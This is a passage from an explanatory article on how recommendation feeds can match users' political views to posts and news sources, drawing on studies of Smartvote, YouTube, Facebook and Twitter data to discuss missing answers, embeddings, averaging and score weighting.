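Filling in missing issues with the user's average works for Cara, whose view on every issue is +2. For Ana, it picks the wrong side and ranks the post she would hate above the one she would love. The method assumes that a person's views are consistently left or right, so it fails for people with mixed views.

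Prediction is more sophisticated, and it is the only one of the four methods that researchers have tested at length on questionnaires like these. *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein, 2024) used the answers of 1,912 Swiss candidates who had completed Smartvote's questionnaire. The researchers hid some answers, and a statistical model used the rest to place each candidate on a two-dimensional political map. The model then predicted the hidden answers from the candidate's place on the map. On answers reduced to yes or no, it was right 77.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for filling in the mean. On the original answer scales, its typical error was 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.380 for the mean. On the scale from −2 to +2, those errors are about 1.2 and 1.5 points.

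An error of 1.2 points is enough to mistake a mild supporter for a mild opponent. The error would probably be larger for ordinary users, because candidates tend to follow their party's platform, which makes their answers easier to predict. In the 2023 data, the three main patterns in candidates' answers accounted for more than half of the variation, while the three main patterns in voters' answers accounted for only about 30%. This fits Broockman's finding that people's views on one issue only weakly predict their views on another. Predictions will be worst for people like Ana, who hold unusual combinations of views.

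Even imperfect predictions can improve the ranking. The Zurich team simulated users who answered only the 31 questions in Smartvote's short questionnaire, and compared their 32 recommended candidates with those they would have been given after answering all 75 questions. The two lists overlapped by about 40% when the unanswered questions were ignored, and by 47% when they were filled in with predictions.

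Asking better questions improved the results much more. After each answer, the team's method chose the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about the remaining answers. With 31 questions chosen this way, the overlap reached 74%, and nine questions matched the short questionnaire's 40%. The simulated users were again candidates, so the gain for real voters may be smaller. But for a feed that can ask new users only a few questions, choosing them one at a time looks more promising than guessing the answers.

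### Why a match on one issue looks too certain

Suppose the feed ranks two posts for Ana, who still has not answered the immigration question. Post A covers taxes, immigration and abortion. Of these, her profile has an answer only on taxes, where she and the post both favor large cuts, so A scores 1. Post B covers taxes, climate and guns, and her profile has answers on all three. B matches her exactly on taxes and climate and is one point off on guns, so it scores (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92. The feed ranks A first, although it has compared only one of A's three issues with her views.

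High scores are easier to get by chance when few issues are compared, because a perfect match requires agreement on every issue. On Smartvote, a user who has answered only one question will tie with every candidate who gave the same answer. In Zurich, which has 1,029 candidates, that may be hundreds of people. The site breaks ties alphabetically by surname.

The usual correction pulls a score towards a baseline when it rests on little evidence:

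adjusted score = n/(n + k) × s + k/(n + k) × m

Here s is the raw score, n is the number of issues compared, and m is the baseline, such as the user's average similarity to all posts. The constant k is the number of issues at which the raw score and the baseline count equally. With m = 0.5 and k = 2, post A's score falls to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.67. Post B's falls to 3/5 × 0.92 + 2/5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so B now ranks first.

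The formula comes from treating each issue as a noisy reading of how well the user and the post match overall. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) uses a more general version, where each survey answer adds to the *precision* of a person's estimated profile. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so it rises as the estimate becomes more certain. If the precision starts at Λ and each answer adds α, then n answers contribute nα/(nα + Λ) of the total precision. Dividing the top and bottom by α gives n/(n + k), with k = Λ/α.

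This also suggests a way to choose k. If the match on one issue correlates with the match on another at r, then k = (1 − r)/r. If matches correlated as weakly as the answers in Broockman's survey, at 0.13, k would be about 6.7, and a score based on one issue would get a weight of only 0.13. These figures are a rough guide, because correlations between matches can differ from correlations between opinions. A designer with enough data could instead try several values of k and keep the one that best predicts how users match on issues hidden from the formula.

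The correction makes sense when the issues compared are a sample of something larger, such as the full content of post A. If a post is only about taxes and the profile has a good answer on taxes, no issues are missing, and the correction would lower the post's score just because it is short.

In the 2026 study, Bachmann's team simulated 1,122 Zurich voters using a voting advice website and compared the 36 candidates recommended after each question with the final 36. After the first few answers, nearly all of the recommended candidates were missing from the final list. To estimate how reliable the current list was, the team used a model to fill in the unanswered questions in up to 1,000 plausible ways, then measured how much the current recommendations overlapped with those from each completion. On average, the estimate was about 6 percentage points away from the true overlap, compared with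 about 9 when the team assumed that every user followed the historical average.

Users respond to such numbers, even wrong ones. In an experiment with 130 people, those who saw an unaltered estimate answered 63 questions on average before stopping, while those who saw an artificially high one stopped after 49. The groups had only about 20 people each, but the difference was statistically significant. A feed that displayed "100% match" based on one answer might similarly persuade users that it knew enough about them.

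### Comparing texts instead of positions

A feed could try to avoid missing answers by comparing texts instead of rating anyone's position. It would compute embeddings for new posts and for the posts a user has read, then rank the new posts by their cosine similarity to the read ones. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* tested this idea on YouTube.

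The researchers used the viewing histories of 128 American adults from 2021 and 2022. An earlier project had replayed these histories through automated accounts and recorded the 30 videos that YouTube recommended in its sidebar after each video. The researchers cut the histories into sessions of ten videos and kept 9,848 sessions with substantial political or social content, from 97 people. GPT-4o mini rated how liberal or conservative each video was. In an earlier check of the prompt, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings.

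The researchers then compared four ways of ordering the same 30 recommendations. The first was YouTube's own order. The second ranked videos by the cosine between each video's embedding and a weighted average of the embeddings of the ten videos in the history, with recent ones counting more. In the third, a language model used short summaries to rank the videos by how well they fitted the history. The fourth added instructions to broaden the range of topics and views and to move conspiratorial or extreme content down. They ran the last two methods with three models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8.

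Each number in the table is the chance that a video of the named type ranks above one not of that type, so a random order would give 0.5. The ranges cover the three models. The figures come from right-leaning sessions because the sample had too few left-leaning ones for reliable results.

| Method | Closest to the video watched next | Same topic as history | Same political side | Conspiratorial or extreme |
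|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's order | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Embeddings | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Language model, fit to history | 0.58–0.64 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Language model, with added limits | 0.51–0.55 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.24–0.43 |

The embedding method moved congenial videos up without being told to consider politics, and the language models did much the same. Both also made the top ten less politically varied. The embedding method's lead in the first column may come partly from the researchers' use of another embedding model to pick the video that counted as closest.

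The last column is less certain than the others. The two people who labelled conspiratorial or extreme videos agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44), and just 62% of the videos the classifier flagged were problematic according to the final human labels. Two of the three models ranked such videos higher when asked only to fit the user's history, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't. Adding the limits moved these videos down for all three models. The limits also removed most of the gain in relevance, though the result was still no worse than YouTube's order.

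In these sessions, videos on the same topic as the history usually came from the same political side too, so the results can't show whether the methods were following topic or side. The researchers therefore built artificial sessions that separated the two. Each history covered one topic from one extreme, such as strongly left-wing videos about abortion. The candidates were videos on the same topic from the opposite side and videos on other topics from the same side.

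| Topic of history | Cosine with same topic, opposite side | Cosine with other topics, same side |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Immigration | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Elections | 0.54 | 0.35 |

For all three topics, the opponent's video was closer. Someone who had watched only videos in favour of abortion rights would be offered videos against abortion before videos that took their side on immigration, so the feed wouldn't match their politics. This happens because an embedding records mainly what a text is about, and two people arguing about abortion use most of the same words.

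The language models also matched by topic on abortion and immigration. On elections, five of the six combinations of model and political side ranked videos from the user's own side higher instead. The researchers suggest that topic was a weaker clue there because election videos also discuss the economy, abortion and immigration. A designer who asked a language model to "fit the history" would therefore unintentionally get matching by topic on some issues and by political side on others.

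A second experiment held the topic fixed and varied only the side. Every method, including embeddings, tended to put the history's own side first. For strongly right-wing histories on immigration, the language models ranked strongly right-wing videos above the others 80% to 89% of the time. Milder histories presented a choice like Dan's between +1 and +2. For moderately right-wing histories on immigration or elections, the methods tended to rank strongly right-wing videos above moderately right-wing ones, as the dot product would. On abortion, they tended to rank the moderately right-wing videos higher, as distance would.

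Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, found the same preference in search. They wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, each pair with one left-leaning and one right-leaning question that took the same angle on the same news story. A left-leaning question about a minimum-wage proposal might mention lifting people out of poverty, while a right-leaning one mentions lost jobs. They ran the questions through five embedding models and an older method that matches words, and all six returned more articles from the questioner's side. The gap for OpenAI's model, which the YouTube researchers also used, was about twice as large as for the four open models. Differences in vocabulary explained little of the gap.

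Embeddings contain some information about political side, but differences in topic outweigh it whenever a feed mixes subjects. A designer could still use embeddings to sort posts by issue, which they do well, and then use rated positions to determine which side each post is on.

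## The source's position and what averaging hides

Some posts, such as a bare link or a cartoon without words, give a rater almost nothing to judge. For these, a feed can use the source's position instead, if it has placed each source on the same scale as its users and posts.

### Where a source's position comes from

The easiest way to assign a source a political position is to copy an expert's rating. AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check rate news outlets from left to right. But many accounts in a feed belong to ordinary people, whom no company rates.

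An audience-based measure works for any source with enough readers. If C conservatives and L liberals have clicked on its stories, then:

score = (C − L)/(C + L)

An outlet with 30 conservative clicks and 10 liberal ones scores +0.5, and one that only liberals read scores −1. The score describes the readers and may have little to do with the text. *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an article from the Associated Press, a news agency, that four outlets published word for word under slightly different headlines. Its click-based score was −0.53 on Business Insider, −0.50 on NBC News, −0.09 on ABC News and +0.55 on the *New York Post*. The paper's own measure, based on the text alone, gave it 0 on all four.

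An audience score of 0 also means only that the two camps clicked equally often. An outlet's score depends on who else is in the data, as it does in joint scaling, a more elaborate version of the same idea.

The remaining method is to average. A feed can rate each of a source's posts and take the mean. For people who mostly share news, it can instead average the ratings of the outlets they link to, as *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* does:

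x = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)/n

Here n is the number of links the account has shared, and each c is the rating of the outlet behind one link. Media Bias/Fact Check's categories become −1 for extreme left, −0.66 for left, −0.33 for left-centre and 0 for centre, and the matching categories on the right get the same numbers with a positive sign. Someone who shares two links to left-centre outlets and one to a right-wing outlet gets (−0.33 − 0.33 + 0.66)/3 = 0, the same score as someone who shares three links to centrist outlets.

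In *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) use the same average on a scale from −3 to +3. Their data are 543 million retweets and quote tweets from the 2020 US election.

### Accounts with no rated links

If an account has shared no rated links, n is 0 and the formula can't be computed, so Li and colleagues leave the user's score undefined. Giving the user a 0 would repeat the mistake of treating a skipped survey question as a centrist answer. The feed would then present the user to Ben as someone who shares his politics, even though the user's politics are unknown.

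The researchers could score only about 13% of the records, because two-thirds had no link. They scored 61% of the records with a link to an outside website, 14% of those with a link to another tweet, and 1.5% of those with no link. To fill the gaps, they also scored users by the politicians those users retweeted. This covered 59% of the records without links, but it classed politicians only as left, centre or right, so a moderate senator and a radical one from the same party counted the same.

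### Two outlets with the same average

The Gazette has five tax posts at +2 and five at −2. The Wire has ten at 0. Both outlets have an average position of 0, although the Gazette has never published a post at 0.

A feed can score a source for a user in two ways. It can average the source's positions and compare the user with the result, which gives the *similarity to the average*. Or it can compare the user with every post and average the comparisons, which gives the *average similarity*. Under the distance formula, the results for taxes are:

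| User's position on taxes | Similarity to the average (either outlet) | Average similarity, Gazette | Average similarity, Wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dan, +1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ana and Cara, +2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ben would leave taxes alone, and the Gazette's average position matches his exactly, but he would disagree with all ten of its posts. Each post is two points from his position and has a similarity of 1 − 2/4, so the average similarity is 0.5.

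Under the distance formula, the similarity to the average can never be lower than the average similarity. The reason is the order in which the steps happen. Ben's position minus the post's is −2 for five of the Gazette's posts and +2 for the other five. Averaging the positions first lets these differences cancel, so the distance comes out as 0. Comparing post by post drops the minus signs before averaging, so nothing can cancel and the distance is 2. In symbols, for a user at u and posts at p₁ to pₙ with mean p̄:

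|u − p̄| ≤ (|u − p₁| + … + |u − pₙ|)/n

A smaller distance means a higher similarity. The two sides are equal when every post is either at the user's position or in the same direction from it. This is true for Ana and Cara, who are at the end of the scale and have every post on their left or at their own position.

With the dot product, averaging a source's posts and then comparing the average with a user gives the same score as comparing each post and then averaging the results. Cara's product with the Gazette's average is 2 × 0 = 0, and her products with its posts are 4 and −4, which also average 0. Comparing post by post and then averaging therefore doesn't fix the problem.

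Averaging the similarities of individual posts can also hide differences between sources under the distance formula. Cara's average similarity is 0.5 for both outlets, but the Gazette has five posts she would love and the Wire has none. This difference matters for a feed that picks only the best posts from each source.

### How much real outlets vary

The Gazette is an extreme case, but Braghieri and colleagues found that most American outlets publish articles with a wide range of slants. They collected nearly all the articles on politics and public affairs that about 100 of the most visited US news sites published in 2019, a total of 1,054,124.

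Two experts rated a random sample of 3,759 articles on a seven-point scale from left to right. They saw only the headline and text, and considered whether an article used partisan vocabulary, whether its stance was closer to one party's, and whether it focused on issues that matter most to one party's supporters. On 6% of the articles, one expert saw a left-wing slant and the other a right-wing one. A research assistant then assessed these articles himself and replaced the rating he disagreed with. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.56 before this step and at 0.72 after it. The lower figure better reflects how well two people agree, because replacing conflicting ratings was bound to raise the correlation.

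The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 3,033 of the rated articles. They first removed the outlets' names from the text so that the model couldn't rely on reputation. On 726 articles they had held back, fine-tuning raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and the experts' average from 0.50 to 0.71. The ordinary correlation reached 0.76. The researchers estimated that even a perfect model would reach only 0.91 on that measure, because the experts' own ratings contain errors.

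Both experts described themselves as weakly liberal, which might have biased the scale. To check, the researchers compared the model's scores for 512 articles with ratings from Ad Fontes, whose panels include one person each from the left, centre and right. The correlation was 0.83. A high correlation doesn't rule out a shifted midpoint, but the articles that the model scored 0 had an average Ad Fontes rating of −0.04, so the midpoints seem to agree as well.

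Slant varies both between outlets' averages and among articles from the same outlet. The Gazette and the Wire have identical averages, so all their variation is within outlets. For the real outlets, the share within outlets was 70%. Rating errors would inflate this figure by making articles from the same outlet look more different than they are. The researchers therefore used the experts' ratings instead of the model's, estimated how much variation the errors added by comparing pairs of ratings of the same article, and subtracted it.

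For example, the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article were 0.88 points apart on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. But at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the other way.

Opinion pieces made up 22% of the articles but more than four-fifths of the strongly slanted ones, meaning those that scored at least 2 points from the centre. Of the opinion pieces, 43% scored that far from the centre, compared with 2% of the rest. A feed could probably avoid much of the problem by giving each outlet separate positions for its news and opinion pages.

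### Do readers see different parts of the same outlet?

An outlet's average would still describe what its readers saw if everyone read a random selection of its articles. Braghieri and colleagues used data from Meta to see whether this was true on Facebook. The data cover only the 231,821 articles that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, and show how many people in each political group clicked on them. Meta estimates a user's politics from the political pages they like, and the researchers converted these estimates into party registration.

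The average article that registered Democrats clicked on scored −0.61, and the average for registered Republicans was +0.16. The gap is 0.78 before rounding, nearly as large as the distance between the *Times* and Fox News. When the researchers replaced each article's score with its outlet's average, the gap fell to about 0.51. For clicks, the gap is thus 53% larger with article scores than with outlet averages, and for shares it is nearly twice as large.

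Conservatives and liberals clicked on different articles from the same outlets. At the *New York Post*, the average article conservatives clicked on was 0.69 points to the right of the average for liberals. At the *New York Times*, the difference was 0.22.

The weakest step is converting liked pages to party registration, which relied on Twitter data. With Meta's own labels, the gap would have been 1.33. But the researchers also had browsing records for a separate panel of people whose party registration was known from official files. When they matched the period and the kind of articles, the estimate from the panel was only 3% larger than the Facebook estimate.

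The panel also recorded how 1,613 registered Democrats and Republicans reached each article in the last three months of 2019. The gap between the parties was 0.52 when people started from social media and 0.50 when they started from an outlet's homepage. Among Democrats and Republicans who read the same outlet, the gap was 0.12 for social media and 0.01 for homepages. People who went to a homepage seem to have chosen an outlet that suited them and then read much the same articles as its other readers. Democrats and Republicans who came from social media also read different articles within the same outlet.

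This contrast is less certain than the Facebook result. Each of the two remaining gaps has a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference between 0.12 and 0.01 could be chance. The contrast is plausible, though, because a homepage shows every visitor roughly the same front page, while a feed delivers single articles chosen by friends, followed pages or the ranking system.

### The *Wall Street Journal* and its two audiences

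In *Curation Bubbles*, Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) examined the same question through audiences. They suspected that people on each side choose stories that help their party, whoever publishes them, and share them with like-minded followers. An outlet could then look moderate because Democrats shared half of its stories and Republicans shared the other half.

They matched 1.6 million Twitter accounts to American voter records, which came with an estimate, from 0 to 100, of how likely each person was to be a Democrat. Each time an account shared a story, the share counted as:

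(50 − estimate)/50

Someone certain to be a Democrat counts as −1, and someone with no chance of being one counts as +1. A story's audience score is the average of these values over its shares, and an outlet's score is the average over the shares of all its stories. The Twitter data covered 369,675 political stories from 718 websites in 2017 and 2018. It excluded quote tweets, which people often use to criticise a story. The Facebook data covered about 215,000 stories from 780 websites between 2017 and early 2021.

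A story's score will differ a little from its outlet's by chance, especially if few people shared it, so the researchers calculated the range expected from chance for each story. The *New York Times* had an average of −0.59, and its shares had a standard deviation of 0.59. For a story with 175 shares, chance alone should rarely move the score by more than 2.57 × 0.59/√175, or about 0.11. An editorial condemning the shooting of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, had 175 shares and scored +0.25, so its audience was clearly different from the paper's usual one. A story counted as atypical only if it was outside its range by at least another 0.1.

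Using this test, Green and colleagues classed 5% of the *Times*'s stories and 21% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s stories on Twitter as atypical. The true figures may be higher, because the ranges for rarely shared stories are so wide that the test would miss many atypical ones.

Very different people shared the *Journal*'s most Democratic and most Republican stories. Its average of −0.34 hides this, because it was close to the −0.39 for all sharing in the Twitter data and would make the *Journal* look like a paper for everyone. "Trump Organization Tied to Deal to Keep Stormy Daniels Quiet" scored −0.69, while "Who Paid for the 'Trump Dossier'?" scored +0.54. Among stories with at least 250 shares, the ten most Democratic were all news reports, mostly bad news for Trump or his party. The ten most Republican were mostly opinion pieces from the paper's conservative editorial page, but they included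 "U.S. Consumer Confidence Hits 14-Year High" (+0.50), which reads like an ordinary economic report but was welcome news for the president's supporters.

Such scores might reflect only an outlet's reputation, as the Associated Press article suggests. As a check, nine graduate students and postdocs judged whether 1,000 of the stories would appeal more to Democrats or to Republicans. Their judgements correlated at 0.75 with the stories' own audience scores and at 0.55 with the outlets' scores. The sample was weighted toward stories whose scores were far from their outlets' scores, so scoring by story would have a smaller advantage in an ordinary sample.

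On both platforms, the share of atypical stories was larger for outlets with scores nearer 0, partly because more combinations of shares produce a score near 0 than an extreme one. Green and colleagues imagine an outlet with fifteen stories that each get fifteen shares. It can score −1 only if Democrats make every share, but it can score about 0 in more than five million ways, from an even split on every story to a split like the Gazette's. A feed built on average positions would pick sources near 0 for Ben, but their averages are the least reliable guide to what he would see.

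A 2023 study of Facebook by González-Bailón and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in the company's own data. As Munger (2025) summarises it in *Unbundling and Abundance*, when the researchers gave each website one score, most users seemed to have a fairly mixed news diet, apart from a cluster of committed conservatives. When they scored each link separately, the middle largely disappeared, the conservative cluster grew and a liberal one appeared. Munger objects that the evidence is out of date, since the Facebook data are from 2020 and the Twitter data in *Curation Bubbles* end in 2018. The objection also applies to Braghieri and colleagues, whose articles are from 2019.

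### Other ways an average misleads

An average can also mislead when it is based on too few posts. If a feed rates two randomly chosen posts from the Gazette's ten, there is a 44% chance that both come from the same side. In that case, the feed would place the outlet at +2 or −2, as far from its true average as the scale allows.

The usual way to handle scores that rest on little evidence is to require a minimum number of posts, but this can exclude most accounts. In the 2024 Twitter data from *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, 219,997 accounts had shared at least one rated link, but only 23,431 had shared at least five. A gentler method is to pull such scores towards a baseline, as with profiles that cover few issues.

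Averages also go out of date. Suppose the Gazette's five posts at +2 are from last year and its five at −2 appeared after a new owner took over. The average of 0 describes neither the old paper nor the new one. A feed can give recent posts more weight, but then the average depends mostly on fewer posts and becomes noisier.

How quickly positions change depends on how finely one measures them. The *Platform Sorting* study followed 6,786 people who posted about both the 2020 and the 2024 US elections on Twitter. Four years later, 96% of those who had leaned left still did, as did 87% of those who had leaned right. Li and colleagues sorted users into seven categories and compared periods only two or three months apart. On average, 76% of the users just left of centre stayed in their category from one period to the next, but only 30% of those just right of centre did. Some of this movement is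 probably noise. One rated link was enough to put a user in a category, so a single retweet could move someone who rarely shares news.

A few frequent posters can also dominate an average. For example, a local group's page might have 100 posts, with 80 written by two members, all at +2, and the other 20 written by twenty members, one each, all at −1. The average post is at +1.4, but the average member is at −0.73. The post average describes what a reader of the page will see, and the member average describes the people in the group. Large outlets can have a similar mixture. In 2019, for example, the *New York Times* published columns by both Paul Krugman, on the left, and Bret Stephens, on the right.

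Audience scores have the same weakness. Green and colleagues note that a small number of accounts do the vast majority of the sharing, and their own scores count every share, so one active account can count many times. Braghieri and colleagues avoided this in their browsing data by giving each person the same total weight.

Finally, a platform may circulate only part of what a source publishes. Braghieri and colleagues found that about 11% of centrist articles reached 100 public shares on Facebook, compared with more than 40% of those at least 2 points from the centre. An outlet with 80 articles at 0 and 20 at −2 has an average of −0.4. If 11% of the centrist articles and 40% of the others circulate widely, people see about nine articles at 0 and eight at −2, which average about −0.95. The outlet's published average would understate its slant on Facebook by more than half.

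Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from what outlets choose to post, what users share or how Facebook ranks posts. For a feed, though, the useful average is of the posts that could reach the user.

### When a source score is worth having

Source scores are cheap to produce. In the 2024 Twitter data, ratings for 3,642 websites were enough to score 1.45 million links. Language models have made it affordable to rate every post, so low cost is no longer the main advantage of source scores. But a source already has a score when it publishes a new post, so the feed can use that score immediately, even if the post is a cartoon that the model can't read.

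Average scores are also stable, because random errors mostly cancel out over many posts. But a model that takes a satirical account literally will make the same mistake on every post, and averaging won't remove it. For ordinary news outlets, averages seem to work well. When Braghieri and colleagues averaged their text-based article scores by outlet, the results correlated at 0.87 with an older measure based on who shared each outlet's stories on Facebook.

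A source score is also harder to manipulate with one post. Suppose an account has published 100 posts at +2 and then words one so carefully that the model rates it 0. The post's own score would put it in front of Ben, but the account's average would fall only to 1.98. An account could still get around this by publishing mild posts for months and then an extreme one, which would be matched using the account's moderate average.

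Source scores work best when a source's stories draw similar audiences. On Twitter, strongly partisan outlets such as the Huffington Post and Breitbart had few stories with atypical audiences, so their averages are a fair guide to most of what they publish. Green and colleagues accept that researchers will sometimes need source scores. They suggest that the two methods may give similar results outside social media, which fits the pattern among people who started from homepages.

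Where a story has its own score, the outlet's score adds little. In the hand-coded sample, the stories' audience scores explained 55% of the variation in the coders' judgements, and adding the outlets' scores raised this to 57%. A feed can also store the spread of each source's posts next to the average, to check how far to trust that average. The spread is 2 for the Gazette and 0 for the Wire, so an average of 0 is a good guess for the Wire's next tax post and a bad one for the Gazette's.

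## Combining post and source scores into a ranking

A feed that scores how well Cara's views match a post, and how well they match the outlet that published it, has to combine the two scores into one number to sort by. It may include the outlet's score because some posts are hard to rate, and the outlet's record is evidence of what they probably argue. It may also include it because Cara may care who is speaking, and prefer a call for tax cuts from an outlet she likes to the same call from one she distrusts.

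These reasons need different formulas. If the outlet is only evidence of the post's political views, it should matter less as the post's rating gets more reliable, and not at all once the rating is certain. If Cara cares who is speaking, the outlet matters just as much even when the rating is perfect.

### When the user cares who is speaking

People react to the speaker. According to *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a 2018 experiment by Hanel and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans agreed more with non-divisive sayings when the researchers credited them to a politician from the participants' own party. When Kim and colleagues asked young adults to build a feed for an imaginary user, participants moved up posts that the user's friends had liked or shared. One participant also moved up a fact-checking outlet because of its reputation.

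The usual formula for this case is a weighted sum:

score = w × post similarity + (1 − w) × source similarity

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. For the source similarity, the feed can use the average similarity of the outlet's posts, which for Cara is 0.5 for both the Gazette and the Wire. Three tax posts then score as follows:

| Post | Post similarity | Source similarity | Score, w = 0.7 | Score, w = 0.3 |
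|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazette, +2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Wire, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gazette, −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The order is the same under both weights because the two outlets are equally close to Cara. The gaps shrink from 0.35 to 0.15, however, so another term in the score, such as predicted engagement, could more easily reverse the order.

For Dan, the order can depend on the weight w. Suppose the Gazette publishes its first call for a modest tax cut, at +1, which matches Dan's position exactly. The post similarity is 1, and his source similarity from the Gazette's earlier posts is 0.5. A Wire post at 0 has post and source similarities of 0.75, so it scores 0.75 whatever the weight. The Gazette post scores 0.85 with w = 0.7, which ranks it above the Wire post, and 0.65 with w = 0.3, which ranks it below. The order switches at w = 0.5, so whoever sets the weight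 has to decide whether Dan would accept an outlet he often disagrees with to get a post he fully agrees with.

The formula also assumes that the user's feelings about a source depend on its politics. Kim and colleagues' participants considered friendship and reputation, which a political similarity score doesn't measure. A list of outlets the user follows or mutes might be a better source term.

### When the source is evidence about the post

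If the outlet is only evidence, the feed should use it to correct the post's position before comparing the post with anyone:

estimate = m + t/(t + s) × (r − m)

Here r is the post's rating, m is the source's average position on the same issue, t is the variance within the source (the square of its spread), and s is the variance of the rating error. The formula takes a weighted average of r and m, with more weight on whichever estimates the post's position more precisely.

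Suppose a rater gives a Gazette post +2. The Gazette's average is 0 and its spread is 2, so t = 4. If the rater is very inaccurate, with a typical error of two points, then s is also 4, the fraction is one half, and the estimate is +1. With a typical error of one point, s = 1, the fraction is 0.8, and the estimate is +1.6.

Equal variances are quite realistic for actual outlets. The ratings of Braghieri and colleagues' two experts correlated at 0.56 before any corrections. If the experts' errors were independent, about 56% of the variation in one expert's ratings was real and 44% was error. With 70% of the real variation lying within outlets, t is about 39% of the total and s is about 44%, so the fraction t/(t + s) is 0.47. A single expert's rating should therefore move about halfway towards the outlet's average.

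The formula can also fail when an outlet's measured spread is 0. The Wire's spread is 0, so t = 0 and every estimate for a Wire post is 0, whatever the post's rating. If the Wire printed its first call for large tax cuts, the post would still be scored 0, as if its rating were a mistake. Ten posts are too few to show that an outlet never varies, so a designer should set a minimum for t, perhaps based on the typical spread across all outlets.

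The Gazette has the opposite problem, because the formula suits outlets whose posts cluster around their average, and none of the Gazette's posts have been near its average. With s = 4, a post rated +2 gets an estimate of +1, which looks like a perfect match for Dan. But the Gazette's posts have all been at +2 or −2. If the rater's errors follow a bell curve, a rating of +2 is about 7.4 times as likely for a post that is really at +2 as for one at −2. The post therefore has about an 88% chance of being at +2, which would give Dan a similarity of 0.75, and a 12% chance of being at −2, which would give him 0.25. His expected similarity is 0.69.

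As with source scores, comparing the user with each possible position and then averaging the results is safer than averaging the positions first. The safer method requires storing how an outlet's posts are distributed, which takes little more space than storing their average and spread.

### Counting the source twice

A designer who uses both formulas can give the source much more influence than intended. With equal variances, the correction moves the Gazette post's rating from +2 to +1, so Cara's post similarity falls from 1 to 0.75. The weighted sum with w = 0.7 is then 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675, compared with 0.85 without the correction.

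The post's own rating counts for only 35% of the score and the outlet for 65%, although the designer believes that the post counts for 70%. This is because half of the post's corrected position comes from the Gazette's average. For Cara, who is at the end of the scale, the rating's actual weight is always w × t/(t + s).

The source can also affect the ranking a third time, through the rater. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* describes a test by Germani and Spitale in which a language model was asked about a statement supporting Taiwan's independence. Agreement was 85% when the statement had no author and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. The test measured agreement, but a model that rates positions could reason the same way. The author would then influence the post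 score, by an amount nobody had chosen, before the feed's own formula took the author into account.

Using both formulas is reasonable if each serves a separate purpose, since Cara may care about the speaker even when the feed knows exactly what the post argues. If the rater can't see the outlet's name, the feed should correct the rating before the designer chooses w, because a weight fitted to uncorrected ratings will include some of the outlet's value as evidence about the post. To measure the preference for an outlet separately, a designer could show people the same post under different outlets' names, so that any difference in how much they like it comes from the name.

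### When to use the source alone

As the rating error grows, t/(t + s) shrinks towards 0 and the estimate approaches the source's average. In the extreme case, the rater can't read the post at all, and the feed can use only the source's average. A post that the rater understands but leaves blank because it takes no side is a different case.

| Post | What the feed can use |
|---|---|
| Wordless cartoon about taxes, from the Wire | The Wire's record on taxes, a good guide |
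| Wordless cartoon about taxes, from the Gazette | The average similarity, 0.5 for Ben |
| Wordless cartoon about climate, from either outlet | Nothing, since neither has covered climate |
| Report of the Senate's vote on a tax bill, from either outlet | No political score |

The second row uses the average similarity because the Gazette's average position would give Ben a false perfect match.

Add News, one of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested, relied on its choice of sources for political balance. The team chose outlets that both NewsGuard and Ad Fontes rated as reliable, and sampled posts from across the political spectrum. To personalise the selection, the ranker took 50 random posts from the user's recent feed and used embeddings to find the news posts most similar to each. It didn't rate the politics of individual posts or try to keep the balance during this step.

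This design takes little work, and Stray and colleagues needed only to add some reliable news, which doesn't require matching anyone's views. However, the personalised selection could lean towards the user's side even if the pool doesn't, because embeddings tend to favour texts on the same side as the starting texts when the topic is the same.

### When a post departs from its source's usual politics

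The evidence formula treats a large gap between a post's score and its source's score as a probable rating error. A study of Facebook suggests that the source may instead be sharing something to attack it.

Magrin, Kobellarz and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news*, examined 4,584 posts from 1,243 public pages, most of them from around Brazil's 2018 presidential election. Each post shared a link to a news article. The article's position, from −1 (left) to +1 (right), came from the politics of the Twitter users who had retweeted it. The page's position came from the mix of left, centre and right articles it had shared. The discrepancy is the distance between them:

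discrepancy = |article's position − page's position|

The researchers sorted the posts into four equal groups by discrepancy. Google's Perspective tool rated the text that pages had written to accompany the article as most toxic in the group with the largest discrepancies. Reactions in this group were also more mixed than in the two middle groups, meaning likes and loves were closer in number to angry and sad reactions. But reactions were just as mixed in the group with the smallest discrepancies, which the researchers couldn't explain. Larger discrepancies were still associated with more mixed reactions in a statistical model that controlled for the article's topic, the text's toxicity and reactions to the same article elsewhere.

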